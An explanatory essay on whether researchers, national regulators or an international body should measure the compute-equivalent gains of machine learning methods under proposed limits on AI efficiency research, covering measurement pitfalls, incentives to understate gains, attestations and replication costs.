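# Who should measure the compute-equivalent gain of a machine learning result: researchers, national regulators or an international body

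## What a compute-equivalent gain is and why it matters who measures it

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new way of training an AI model reduces the computation needed to match the results of an older one. If the new way needs half the computation, the gain is 2. Researchers use the measure to track how quickly training methods improve. Some proposals for halting or slowing the development of the most capable AI systems would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and such a rule could apply to results whose gain exceeds a set threshold. No law or treaty contains such a rule yet. Whether one could work depends heavily on who measures the gain, because even careful teams can get different answers for the same method.

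### Compute, loss and the baseline recipe

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters so that later predictions improve slightly. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Training compute is the total over the whole run. People write these totals in powers of ten, so 1e21 FLOP means a 1 followed by 21 zeros. Eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would take three or four days to perform 1e21 FLOP at typical efficiency. Commercial models take far more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model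 DeepSeek-R1 at about 4e24 FLOP. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models each took less than 1e26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The usual measure of performance is loss. It is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next in a long stretch of text that was not in its training data. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. A loss of 5.3 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a blind choice among 200 equally likely tokens. The 200 is the model's perplexity, which is another way to express the loss.

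In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He also notes that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning turns the raw model into an assistant. A gain measured by loss therefore misses improvements to that second stage alone. The gap is probably large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

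A gain is a ratio, so it also needs a fixed baseline recipe to compare against. The recipe specifies one model architecture, one body of training text, one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), one optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues used a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters, and trained it on a public collection of web text. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

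Holding the tokenizer fixed matters because it affects perplexity per token. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token without making its models any better. Training data raises a harder problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired the public training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years. Because the data varied, they could not compare the models by loss, so they scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 1e19 FLOP, better data accounted for a gain of 12.0 and better models for 3.7. A baseline recipe that freezes the data makes loss usable but leaves out what was, in their experiments, the larger source of progress.

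### The formula and a worked example

Call the baseline method A and the new method A′. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the baseline's compute, C. If training with A′ on C/f(C) operations matches the performance of training with A on C operations, then the gain at C is f(C). Rearranged for someone who has just finished both runs:

f(C) = C ÷ (the compute A′ takes to match A trained with C)

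Suppose the baseline takes 1e21 FLOP to reach a given loss and the new method takes 8e20. The gain is 1e21 ÷ 8e20 = 1.25, so the new method uses a fifth less compute. If a rule sets the gain threshold for restricted research at 1.2, the result counts as restricted.

Small differences in measurement can move a result outside the rule. A team that reports 8.4e20 FLOP for the new method, 5 percent more than the true figure, gets a gain of 1.19 and falls outside it. A team that tunes the baseline a little better, so that it reaches the same loss with 9.5e20 FLOP, also gets 1.19. Neither difference would look strange in a published paper.

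The formula includes C because a gain can change with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method with a gain of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and 4 at 1e25 FLOP. Under a threshold of 1.2, that method would be unrestricted at the smaller scale and restricted at the larger one, so a rule would have to specify the scale as well as the threshold.

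Measured gains give some feeling for what 1.2 would catch. The figures below are those that Gundlach and colleagues obtained on their small transformer.

| Change to the recipe | Gain | Against a threshold of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 | below |
| Simpler normalization (layer norm to RMSNorm, a way of keeping values in range) | 1.09 | below |
| Newer activation function (GeLU to SwiGLU) | 1.17 | below |
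| Rotary encoding of word positions, in place of the original sinusoidal kind | 1.44 | above |
| AdamW optimizer in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 | above |
| Normalizing before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 | above |

So the threshold would have covered several standard parts of today's models if it had applied when they were new. Honest researchers would also have disagreed about which results crossed it. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.44 and list two other estimates: about 1.7 from Sanderson and colleagues, and 1.1 to 1.3 from Biderman and colleagues. The threshold falls within the last range. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on the length of the text sequences used in training, which each team normally chooses for itself.

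The joint gain from several changes can also be much smaller than their separate gains imply. Gundlach and colleagues compared a model that had four changes with one that had none and found a gain of only 1.33, where separate measurements had implied 3.55. A regulator who multiplied declared gains together would therefore overstate progress, but looking at each result in isolation could miss it. Five results at 1.15 each would fall below a threshold of 1.2, yet together they could nearly double efficiency if they combined well.

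### Why anyone would restrict efficiency research

Capability depends on both computing power and the methods that use it, so it can keep rising under a cap on computing power as methods improve. The research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes this as software progress, meaning that better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for the same capability. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt, start from a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes 2.7e25 FLOP to train now could be matched under a cap of 1e24 FLOP in three years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, which would shorten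 the wait to between ten and fourteen months. DeepSeek has shown that better methods can make up for weaker hardware. With export controls limiting its access to the best chips, it completed the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on stronger chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies under a limit on loss would keep finding better methods, which rivals could steal and the companies could use as soon as the limit lapsed. Restricting research while leaving compute alone looks no more promising. Many gains from better methods grow with scale, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as moderate evidence that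 such a policy would fail.

The objection to such limits is that they burden useful science, and their proponents largely concede this. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. Their draft exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. The exemption helps less than it might, because a researcher who only wants to improve a model that reads X-rays may find a better optimizer that works equally well for a general-purpose model. The burden would also extend beyond large companies. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports Peter Barnett's finding that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, or about 1e21 FLOP, which is within reach of many university groups. Scher warns that badly implemented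 restrictions would damage research that nobody meant to restrict.

A numerical threshold partly addresses this. It would exempt small refinements, and researchers would know where the limit is. But it would require people to measure results that they might never have measured so carefully, and nobody can know the gain until someone has done the experiment. A gain threshold can therefore govern whether a team publishes a method, scales it up or uses it in a product, but it cannot prevent the discovery.

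Existing drafts restrict research by category and set no numerical threshold for it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and monitor those between 1e22 and 1e24. The research it covers includes improvements that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" behind general-purpose systems, but it doesn't define "dramatically" with a number. Scher, writing on how states could verify such restrictions, deliberately leaves their boundary open. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also use categories, which they base on how companies use their computing power. They would rather catch some harmless work than let harmful work through. The threshold of 1.2 is therefore an assumption for the sake of argument. Even with categories, though, an official would have to decide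 whether a saving is dramatic, and would soon want to know how large it is.

### Three candidates and four tests

The researchers who found the method could measure the gain and declare it to an authority, which is known as self-certification. A national regulator could measure it, with its own staff or through auditors, or an international body could measure it on behalf of all the states in an agreement. These options can be combined, as some proposals for related problems already do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power among different uses and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. The draft agreement of Scher and colleagues assigns work to both a domestic agency and an international technical body.

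At present the companies do their own measuring. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on them. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to calculate that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The calculation is independent, but the data come from OpenAI, which scored 13 models on text from its own codebase. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not say who would adjudicate his limits, and they want a third party to do it.

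The candidates can be compared on four criteria. The first is whether they would report the gain honestly. A researcher who wants to keep working on a method benefits from a low figure, and a government that wants its industry to stay ahead may benefit from one too. The example above shows how small a distortion would be enough to serve those interests.

Measuring a compute-equivalent gain takes at least two training runs, one for each method, and usually many more, because the comparison is fair only if both methods have been tuned. Gundlach and colleagues needed three days on eight older Nvidia chips for their final experiments, even though their models were tiny.

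Secrecy is also a problem, because whoever repeats the training must have the method or some way of running it without seeing it, and an unpublished method may be among a company's most valuable assets. Pachocki acknowledges that even OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Competitors would learn much more from the method behind those figures.

The last test is whether other states would believe the result. Scher assumes that countries would not trust each other to enforce an agreement on themselves. Even if a regulator in Washington measured an American company's gain honestly, at reasonable cost and without a leak, officials in Beijing would have only the regulator's word for the result.

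## Self-certification and the incentive to understate

Under self-certification, a team gives the authority a number it has produced itself, much as Pachocki supplied OpenAI's own loss figures. A dishonest team would rarely need to invent data, because producing the number requires several legitimate choices, and almost any of them can move a result across a threshold of 1.2.

### From baseline to declaration

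The team first chooses what to compare its result against. Gundlach and colleagues found that measured progress depends heavily on this choice. The same series of new methods can seem to improve exponentially against one older algorithm and not at all against another. A team that wants to report a small gain will pick the strongest recent method it can plausibly call standard.

An authority can remove that choice by prescribing a baseline recipe, but it must then decide whether the team may retune it. In the earlier example, the baseline took 1e21 FLOP and the new method 8e20, a gain of 1.25. Suppose the team spends two more weeks tuning the baseline's learning rate and batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments), and the baseline now reaches the same loss with 9e20. The gain falls to 9e20 ÷ 8e20 = 1.125, and the result is unrestricted. The team hasn't falsified anything,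 and most methodologists would ask for a carefully tuned baseline.

The authority could also freeze the baseline's settings, but it might freeze bad ones. Several teams used the recipe that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020 as their baseline for small models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only this recipe's learning rate made training up to twice as efficient. If a regulator had frozen that recipe, a team could have crossed the threshold just by changing the learning rate.

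If the team then tunes the new method badly, so that it needs 9e20 FLOP instead of 8e20, the gain against the original baseline is 1e21 ÷ 9e20 = 1.11. A tiny difference in loss is enough to cause this shift. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in estimated compute. At that rate, the extra eighth of compute in this example corresponds to a loss about 0.6 percent higher.

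Giving two methods equal but inadequate tuning can also put the newer one at a disadvantage. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with Muon, a newer one that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a unit instead of number by number. They tried 23 combinations of settings for each. Measured by average loss over the run, a combination picked at random was on average 7.5 percent worse than the best one for AdamW and 13.7 percent worse for Muon. With ten tries, both gaps fell below 1 percent. So a team that gives each optimizer only one try handicaps Muon, even though it appears to treat the two equally. The models were very small (the largest language model had 34 million parameters), and the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

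The team must also choose the size of the run and the level of performance both methods must reach. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it displaced, and found a gain of 7.9 at one target loss and 29 at a more demanding one. A team with a method like that and a reason to understate its gain would choose the easier target. The gain also depends on the kind of performance measured. Muon lowers pretraining loss faster than AdamW, but Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data the AdamW models were better after fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower material. The order reversed sooner in larger models. Someone who wanted to show that Muon brings no gain could therefore measure after fine-tuning and cite a good scientific reason for doing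 so.

If the rule requires pretraining loss as the measure, the team can understate its gain by making the loss look worse. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Kaplan warned that changes to training can do this without weakening the model, and that a company could avoid a limit this way at almost no cost. He was discussing company-wide limits on loss, but the same changes would lower a declared gain. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical losses but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability, so a declaration based on loss would miss the difference in ability.

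The measured gain also depends on what counts as compute in the runs. Muon does extra arithmetic at every adjustment. Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, arguing that good software keeps the extra work below 10 percent. Qiu and colleagues count operations but leave out the optimizer's own. If such work adds 5 percent to the 8e20 FLOP in the example, including it lowers the gain to 1.19. Measuring hours instead of operations can change the result much more. On the two language models that Akhtar and colleagues trained, Muon won at equal data but AdamW won at equal training time, because the basic version of Muon's software processed text less than half as fast. They caution that better software and larger models would narrow the difference. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, lists five budgets for judging an optimizer (tokens, gradient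 evaluations, operations, time and memory) and notes that which optimizer wins can depend on the budget used.

Two runs that differ only in their random starting values end at slightly different losses, so a team can make several runs and submit a weak one. It can also stop a run early, which hides the advantage of a method that pulls ahead only at the end. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during that phase, some of them more than once.

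Finally, the team declares a number. It may also decide how many results to declare. If a single change with a gain of 1.25 consists of two parts worth about 1.12 each, the team could declare them as separate small refinements.

| What the team does | Baseline (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Declared gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures as the rule intends | 1e21 | 8e20 | 1.25 |
| Counts 5 percent of extra optimizer arithmetic | 1e21 | 8.4e20 | 1.19 |
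| Tunes the baseline beyond the reference | 9e20 | 8e20 | 1.125 |
| Tunes the new method poorly | 1e21 | 9e20 | 1.11 |
| Does both kinds of tuning | 9e20 | 9e20 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a method that saves a fifth of the compute appears to save none. Every figure in the table could come from a real run with an accurate log.

### What happened when a Stanford team measured again

These choices have already distorted published results, mostly upwards. Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared AdamW with ten other optimizers under common conditions. Earlier papers had mostly claimed that the newer optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as efficiently as AdamW, but few developers of large models had switched. The main exception was the developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model trained with a variant of Muon.

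The team trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, all with the same architecture, text and tokenizer. It also varied the amount of text, from the usual 20 tokens per parameter up to eight times as much. Most of the effort went into tuning. For each optimizer, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they extrapolated those settings from the smaller models. They checked the extrapolation with one full search for AdamW, and the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

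To turn losses into gains, the researchers fitted a curve to AdamW's results, showing how its loss fell as it trained on more text. For each rival optimizer, they used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, then divided that by the number of tokens the rival had used. The result is a gain in tokens, which equals the gain in compute if the rival needs negligible extra compute for each adjustment to the model's weights.

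| Optimizer | Earlier claim | Result in Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 on models up to 520 million parameters, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 on models up to 520 million parameters, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Mars, Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average for optimizers of their type |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain below 500 million parameters |

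No optimizer exceeded 1.4 at any size. At 1.2 billion parameters, the small remaining advantage in loss no longer produced better scores on a set of standard tests. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15, and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98.

Wen and colleagues blame most of the discrepancy on weak baselines. At least five of the earlier papers compared their optimizer with AdamW as set up in the GPT-3 recipe, where a better learning rate alone could have made AdamW up to twice as fast. Others used the same settings for both optimizers, which is unfair because the best settings can differ. Lion, one of the eleven, works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Sophia's developers tuned their baseline properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which held AdamW to a lower learning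 rate than it could otherwise have used. The Soap paper was among the few whose researchers tuned the baseline independently, and its claim came closest to the new measurement.

Even in this search, the team treated any configuration within 0.0064 of the best loss as good enough when deciding which settings needed retuning. At a loss of about 3.26, that tolerance corresponds to about 4 percent of compute, using Qiu and colleagues' conversion. A shift of that size would make a true gain of 1.25 appear to be almost exactly 1.2.

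Other careful teams disagree with the Stanford figures. Qiu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 at every size, provided that they adjusted its learning rate and weight decay for model size using rules they had worked out. When they scaled Muon by a rule that suits AdamW, the gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. A team that wanted to report a low number could therefore get one in a defensible way by applying the old method's rule to the new method. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again put ordinary Muon at about 1.1 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but a version that holds the size of each weight matrix constant reached 1.2 to 1.3. A team could declare the ordinary version and later adopt the other as a routine adjustment.

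It is also unclear what happens at larger sizes. Wen and colleagues predicted from their 2025 measurements that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports that Muon and Soap consistently beat AdamW in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. The prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least for Nvidia's version of the recipe. Ranganath (2026) writes in *Navigating LLM Valley* that papers differ in so many details that a reader can hardly tell whether a gain comes from a better optimizer, a poorly tuned baseline or a favorable choice of scale. An authority reading declarations would have the same difficulty.

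### How a threshold would turn the incentive round

Researchers benefit from publishing a high number, because a paper that reports a speedup of 2 will attract more readers than one that reports 1.1. They have also spent months on their own method and perhaps an afternoon on the baseline, so published figures can drift upwards without anyone cheating. Under a gain threshold, researchers would benefit from declaring a low number, because a team that declares 1.15 would be allowed to continue and a team that declares 1.25 would not. The team would still choose the baseline, settings, scale and target, and would now have a reason to choose ones that make the gain look smaller.

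People are also less likely to notice an understated gain than an exaggerated one. If a paper exaggerates a speedup, other researchers will try the method, and some will find that the gain is smaller than claimed. This eventually corrected the claims in the optimizer papers, if only roughly. But hardly anyone will repeat an experiment that reported a gain of only 1.1, so understated gains would go uncorrected unless someone had the job of looking for them.

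A company that publishes or advertises its method would also have a reason not to understate the gain. It would find it hard to tell investors that the method halves training costs while declaring a compute-equivalent gain of 1.15 to a regulator. But companies often keep their most important methods secret, and the regulator then has no public claim to compare with the declaration.

How large would the risk of discovery have to be? Let B be the value to a team of continuing its work, F the penalty for understatement, and q the chance that an authority catches it. A team that declares honestly has to stop, which counts as zero. A team that understates keeps B with probability 1 − q. With probability q it loses B and pays F. Its expected payoff is

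(1 − q)B − qF

This is positive when B is greater than q(B + F), so understating pays whenever

q < B ÷ (B + F)

Suppose the penalty F is four times B, the value of continuing. The threshold B ÷ (B + F) is then 0.2, so understating has a positive expected payoff if q, the chance of being caught, is below 20 percent. The expected payoff is 0.9B − 0.4B = 0.5B when q is 10 percent, and 0.7B − 1.2B = −0.5B when q is 30 percent. Because q is the audit rate multiplied by the detection power, at least a fifth of declarations would have to be re-measured to deter understating, even if re-measurement caught every understatement it checked.

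An authority that can't catch a larger share of understatements has to raise the penalty. If it catches 5 percent of them, the penalty must be at least 19 times the gain from understating, and if it catches 1 percent, at least 99 times. For a university group, that gain may be a few papers and a grant. For a leading company, it could be a good part of the business, and a fine of 19 times that amount would be more than the company could pay.

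The formula assumes that a team loses everything when it is caught, but a company that has trained with a method for a year before discovery keeps the models, or at least what it learned from them. If half of B survives, the break-even point with F = 4B rises from 20 to about 22 percent. A more serious problem for the authority is that a penalty normally requires proof of wrongdoing, and a team that tuned its method badly can say that it did its best. If the authority can correct the number but cannot punish the team, F is zero and the break-even point is 100 percent, so the team can expect to gain from understating unless it is certain to be caught.

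However, the calculation assumes a team that cares only about its expected payoff. Many researchers would report honestly without any audit, out of professional pride or because they accept the purpose of the rule. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would by itself reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls this estimate speculative. The formula shows how far the authority would be relying on a team's honesty rather than on audits.

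### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car makers in the United States have long worked under a rule of this kind. They test their own vehicles for emissions and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which certifies the model for sale. For diesel cars of the late 2000s, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. Volkswagen's diesels met this limit in laboratory tests.

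In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars as they drove through cities, along motorways and over hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers had them tested in a California state laboratory.

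The explanation was in the engine software, which used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official test, and switched on the full emission controls only then. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering regulators technical excuses and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In 2017 the company agreed to pay 4.3 billion dollars in American criminal and civil penalties, and its total costs eventually passed 30 billion euros.

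By then Volkswagen had sold such cars in the United States for about six years. Since the penalty F turned out to be enormous, the people responsible presumably thought the probability of detection q was very small, if they thought about it in those terms at all. They were nearly right, because repeating the official test would not have caught them, and someone had to measure emissions under conditions that Volkswagen had not chosen.

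The Volkswagen case is discouraging for a gain threshold in two respects. Volkswagen needed illegal software to pass, and investigators could point to the code, whereas a research team could understate its gain with a lazy search for the learning rate and leave no incriminating evidence. The engineers in West Virginia could also obtain the cars and drive them, but nobody outside a company can do that with an unpublished training method. However, a gain of 20 recorded as 1.1 would be much harder to explain as poor tuning than a gain of 1.25 recorded as 1.1.

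### What speaks for letting researchers measure

Self-certification leaves much room for distortion, but it has practical advantages that no outside body can easily match. The researchers know which of their method's settings are delicate, how these should change with model size, and what a healthy run looks like. An outsider without that knowledge can mismeasure the gain in good faith. Wen and colleagues compare their results with those of Semenov and colleagues, who benchmarked optimizers at about the same time and ranked Muon below Mars. They trace much of the disagreement to batch size, because Semenov's team had tuned most thoroughly with small batches, where Muon's advantage shrinks. They also point to learning rates that Semenov's team had carried over from smaller models. If a regulator's staff made such a mistake, they would understate the gain themselves.

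The research team already has the code, the training text and the logs. It has usually done most of the comparison too, because it needs to know whether a method works before spending money on a large run. Declaring the result adds little cost, and the party that wants to continue the work pays it, whereas a full rerun with tuning would need its own budget. The team also doesn't have to share confidential material with outsiders.

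University groups can produce so many innovations that an authority could not measure them all. Most would be far below the threshold, and for a gain of 1.02 it hardly matters whether the team measured 1.01 or 1.03. Inaccurate measurement is a problem only for results near or above the threshold, where B is also largest.

An authority could limit the team's choices but still let it do the measurement. It could fix the loss target, the scale and the way of counting operations, and require as many tuning runs for the new method as for the baseline. It could ask the team to register all this before the decisive runs, much as Scher proposes that laboratories register research plans in advance. These rules would stop a team from picking the least favourable target after seeing the results. A team could still put little effort into finding good settings, and Akhtar and colleagues note that an equal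 number of tries does not guarantee an equally thorough search.

### Signed attestations

Another answer to the incentive problem is to make individuals liable for the number. Scher suggests that organizations likely to conduct restricted research should regularly submit statements that they are neither doing nor planning any, signed by five or more employees from different divisions. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify the company's financial reports. Section 906 sets prison terms of up to ten years for knowingly certifying a false report and up to twenty for doing so wilfully.

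Requiring engineers to sign a declared gain personally would change the incentive to understate it. The company gets most of the value of continuing and bears most of any fine, whereas an engineer who signs a false declaration gains perhaps a bonus and risks prison. If that engineer regards the penalty as 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, understating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 1 percent. Requiring several signatures also means that several people know what happened, and any of them might talk. Scher notes that the American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. A similar reward could raise the chance of discovery without any training runs.

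Scher considers attestations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The case of Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, supports his caution. Five former finance chiefs of Scrushy's hospital company, HealthSouth, pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, and several testified that he had directed it. Scrushy maintained that they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. A signed attestation helps prosecutors only if they can prove that the signatory knew it was false.

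The wording of a declaration about gains would therefore matter a great deal. An engineer can sincerely believe "The gain is 1.15" after a half-hearted search. It would be harder to sign a statement that the declared figure comes from the team's best run, that the attached list of runs is complete, and that the signatory knows of no settings that would produce a higher gain. A better run in the company's logs would then prove the declaration false. Scher mentions a ledger of code, cryptographically signed so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, which inspectors could examine later. If the ledger also covered training runs, prosecutors could check the declaration against it. A team that takes care never to make the better run could still sign truthfully, but it would have to do without good settings for as long as it expected anyone to check, and so would lose some of the benefit it is trying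 to protect.

### Companies' own effective-compute triggers

AI companies have already written rules for themselves that depended on their own measurements of gain. The rules used effective compute, which is raw computing power adjusted for better methods. A run with twice the FLOP and a gain of 2 counts as four times the effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new safety evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one tested, and defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to risk.

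None of those versions is still in force. OpenAI's April 2025 replacement makes testing depend on whether a model could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic adopted a new policy in February 2026 that relies on regular risk reports, and Google DeepMind has revised its framework more than once.

The triggers show that companies considered a gain measurable enough to act on, but they are weak evidence of whether companies would measure honestly under a legal threshold. Each company made its own estimate, and the policies did not specify a baseline recipe or a tuning procedure that an outsider could have followed. A company that had doubled its raw compute and measured a gain of 1.8 instead of 2 would have calculated a 3.6-fold increase, short of Anthropic's trigger. But reaching the trigger only obliged it to run safety tests, many of which it would probably have run anyway.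 B was the expense and delay of those tests, whereas under a gain threshold it would be the right to go on using the method.

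## What replication involves, costs and can show

An outsider who doubts a declared gain can read the team's records, rerun the team's code or rebuild the whole comparison. The most expensive of these checks costs thousands of times as much as the cheapest and exposes far more kinds of misreporting. But a team that wants to stay below a threshold is claiming that its gain is small, and no amount of replication can prove that claim.

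### From reading logs to training at several scales

Reading the logs costs almost nothing. A careful reader can recompute the loss from saved outputs, add up the operations and check whether the declared run was the best one on file. The reader can also see how thoroughly the team searched for good settings. If the lowest loss came at the highest learning rate tried, the team stopped too soon, because a higher rate might have done better. Language models can do much of this reading. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 grade 396 attempts to reproduce machine learning papers, using only the logs and saved files. Its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But a reader cannot easily tell whether someone edited the logs or left out a run made on other machines.

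Rerunning the team's own code exposes edited logs and results that depended on an unlucky random start. With complete code and matching hardware, a rerun can be very accurate. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, reran the successive record-holding programs of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100s. On their own cluster they matched the original times almost exactly. But a rerun doesn't correct poor tuning. If the team chose a bad learning rate, the rerun uses the same rate and reproduces the understated gain.

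To catch poor tuning, the replicator has to search for good settings for both the baseline and the new method, which raises the number of runs from a handful to dozens. The Stanford team did this for AdamW and its ten alternatives.

Retuning still relies on the team's code, which may have faults that hold the method back whatever the settings, such as an error in how it shuffles the training text. Rewriting the method from its description avoids inheriting such faults, but it takes a lot of skilled labour and often fails. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long effort by Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. In ordinary science, a failed replication embarrasses the original team, but under a gain threshold it would help a team that had declared little or no gain, because a replicator who botches the new code will find the same.

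Finally, the team repeats the whole comparison with training runs of several sizes. If it tested only one size, it might happen to choose one where its method has little effect.

### What the runs cost

An H100 performs about 4e14 useful operations per second during training, so a run of 1e21 FLOP takes 2.5 million chip-seconds, or 694 chip-hours. The rental price in late November 2026 was 2.95 dollars per chip-hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One run therefore costs about 2,050 dollars.

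The number of runs depends on how thorough the replicator wants to be. The estimates below assume two methods, 20 combinations of settings for each, and three runs with different random starting values wherever a plan calls for repeats. Plans with three scales use the full scale, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it. Repeating the full-scale work at the two smaller scales adds only 11 percent to its cost.

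| Plan | Full scale 1e21 FLOP | Full scale 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Run each method once with the team's settings | 4,100 dollars | 4.1 million dollars |
| Run each method three times with the team's settings | 12,300 dollars | 12.3 million dollars |
| Tune at the two smaller scales, predict the best settings for full scale, run each method three times there | 22,000 dollars | 22 million dollars |
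| Tune at all three scales, repeating only the best settings | 100,000 dollars | 100 million dollars |
| Tune at all three scales, repeating every setting | 273,000 dollars | 273 million dollars |

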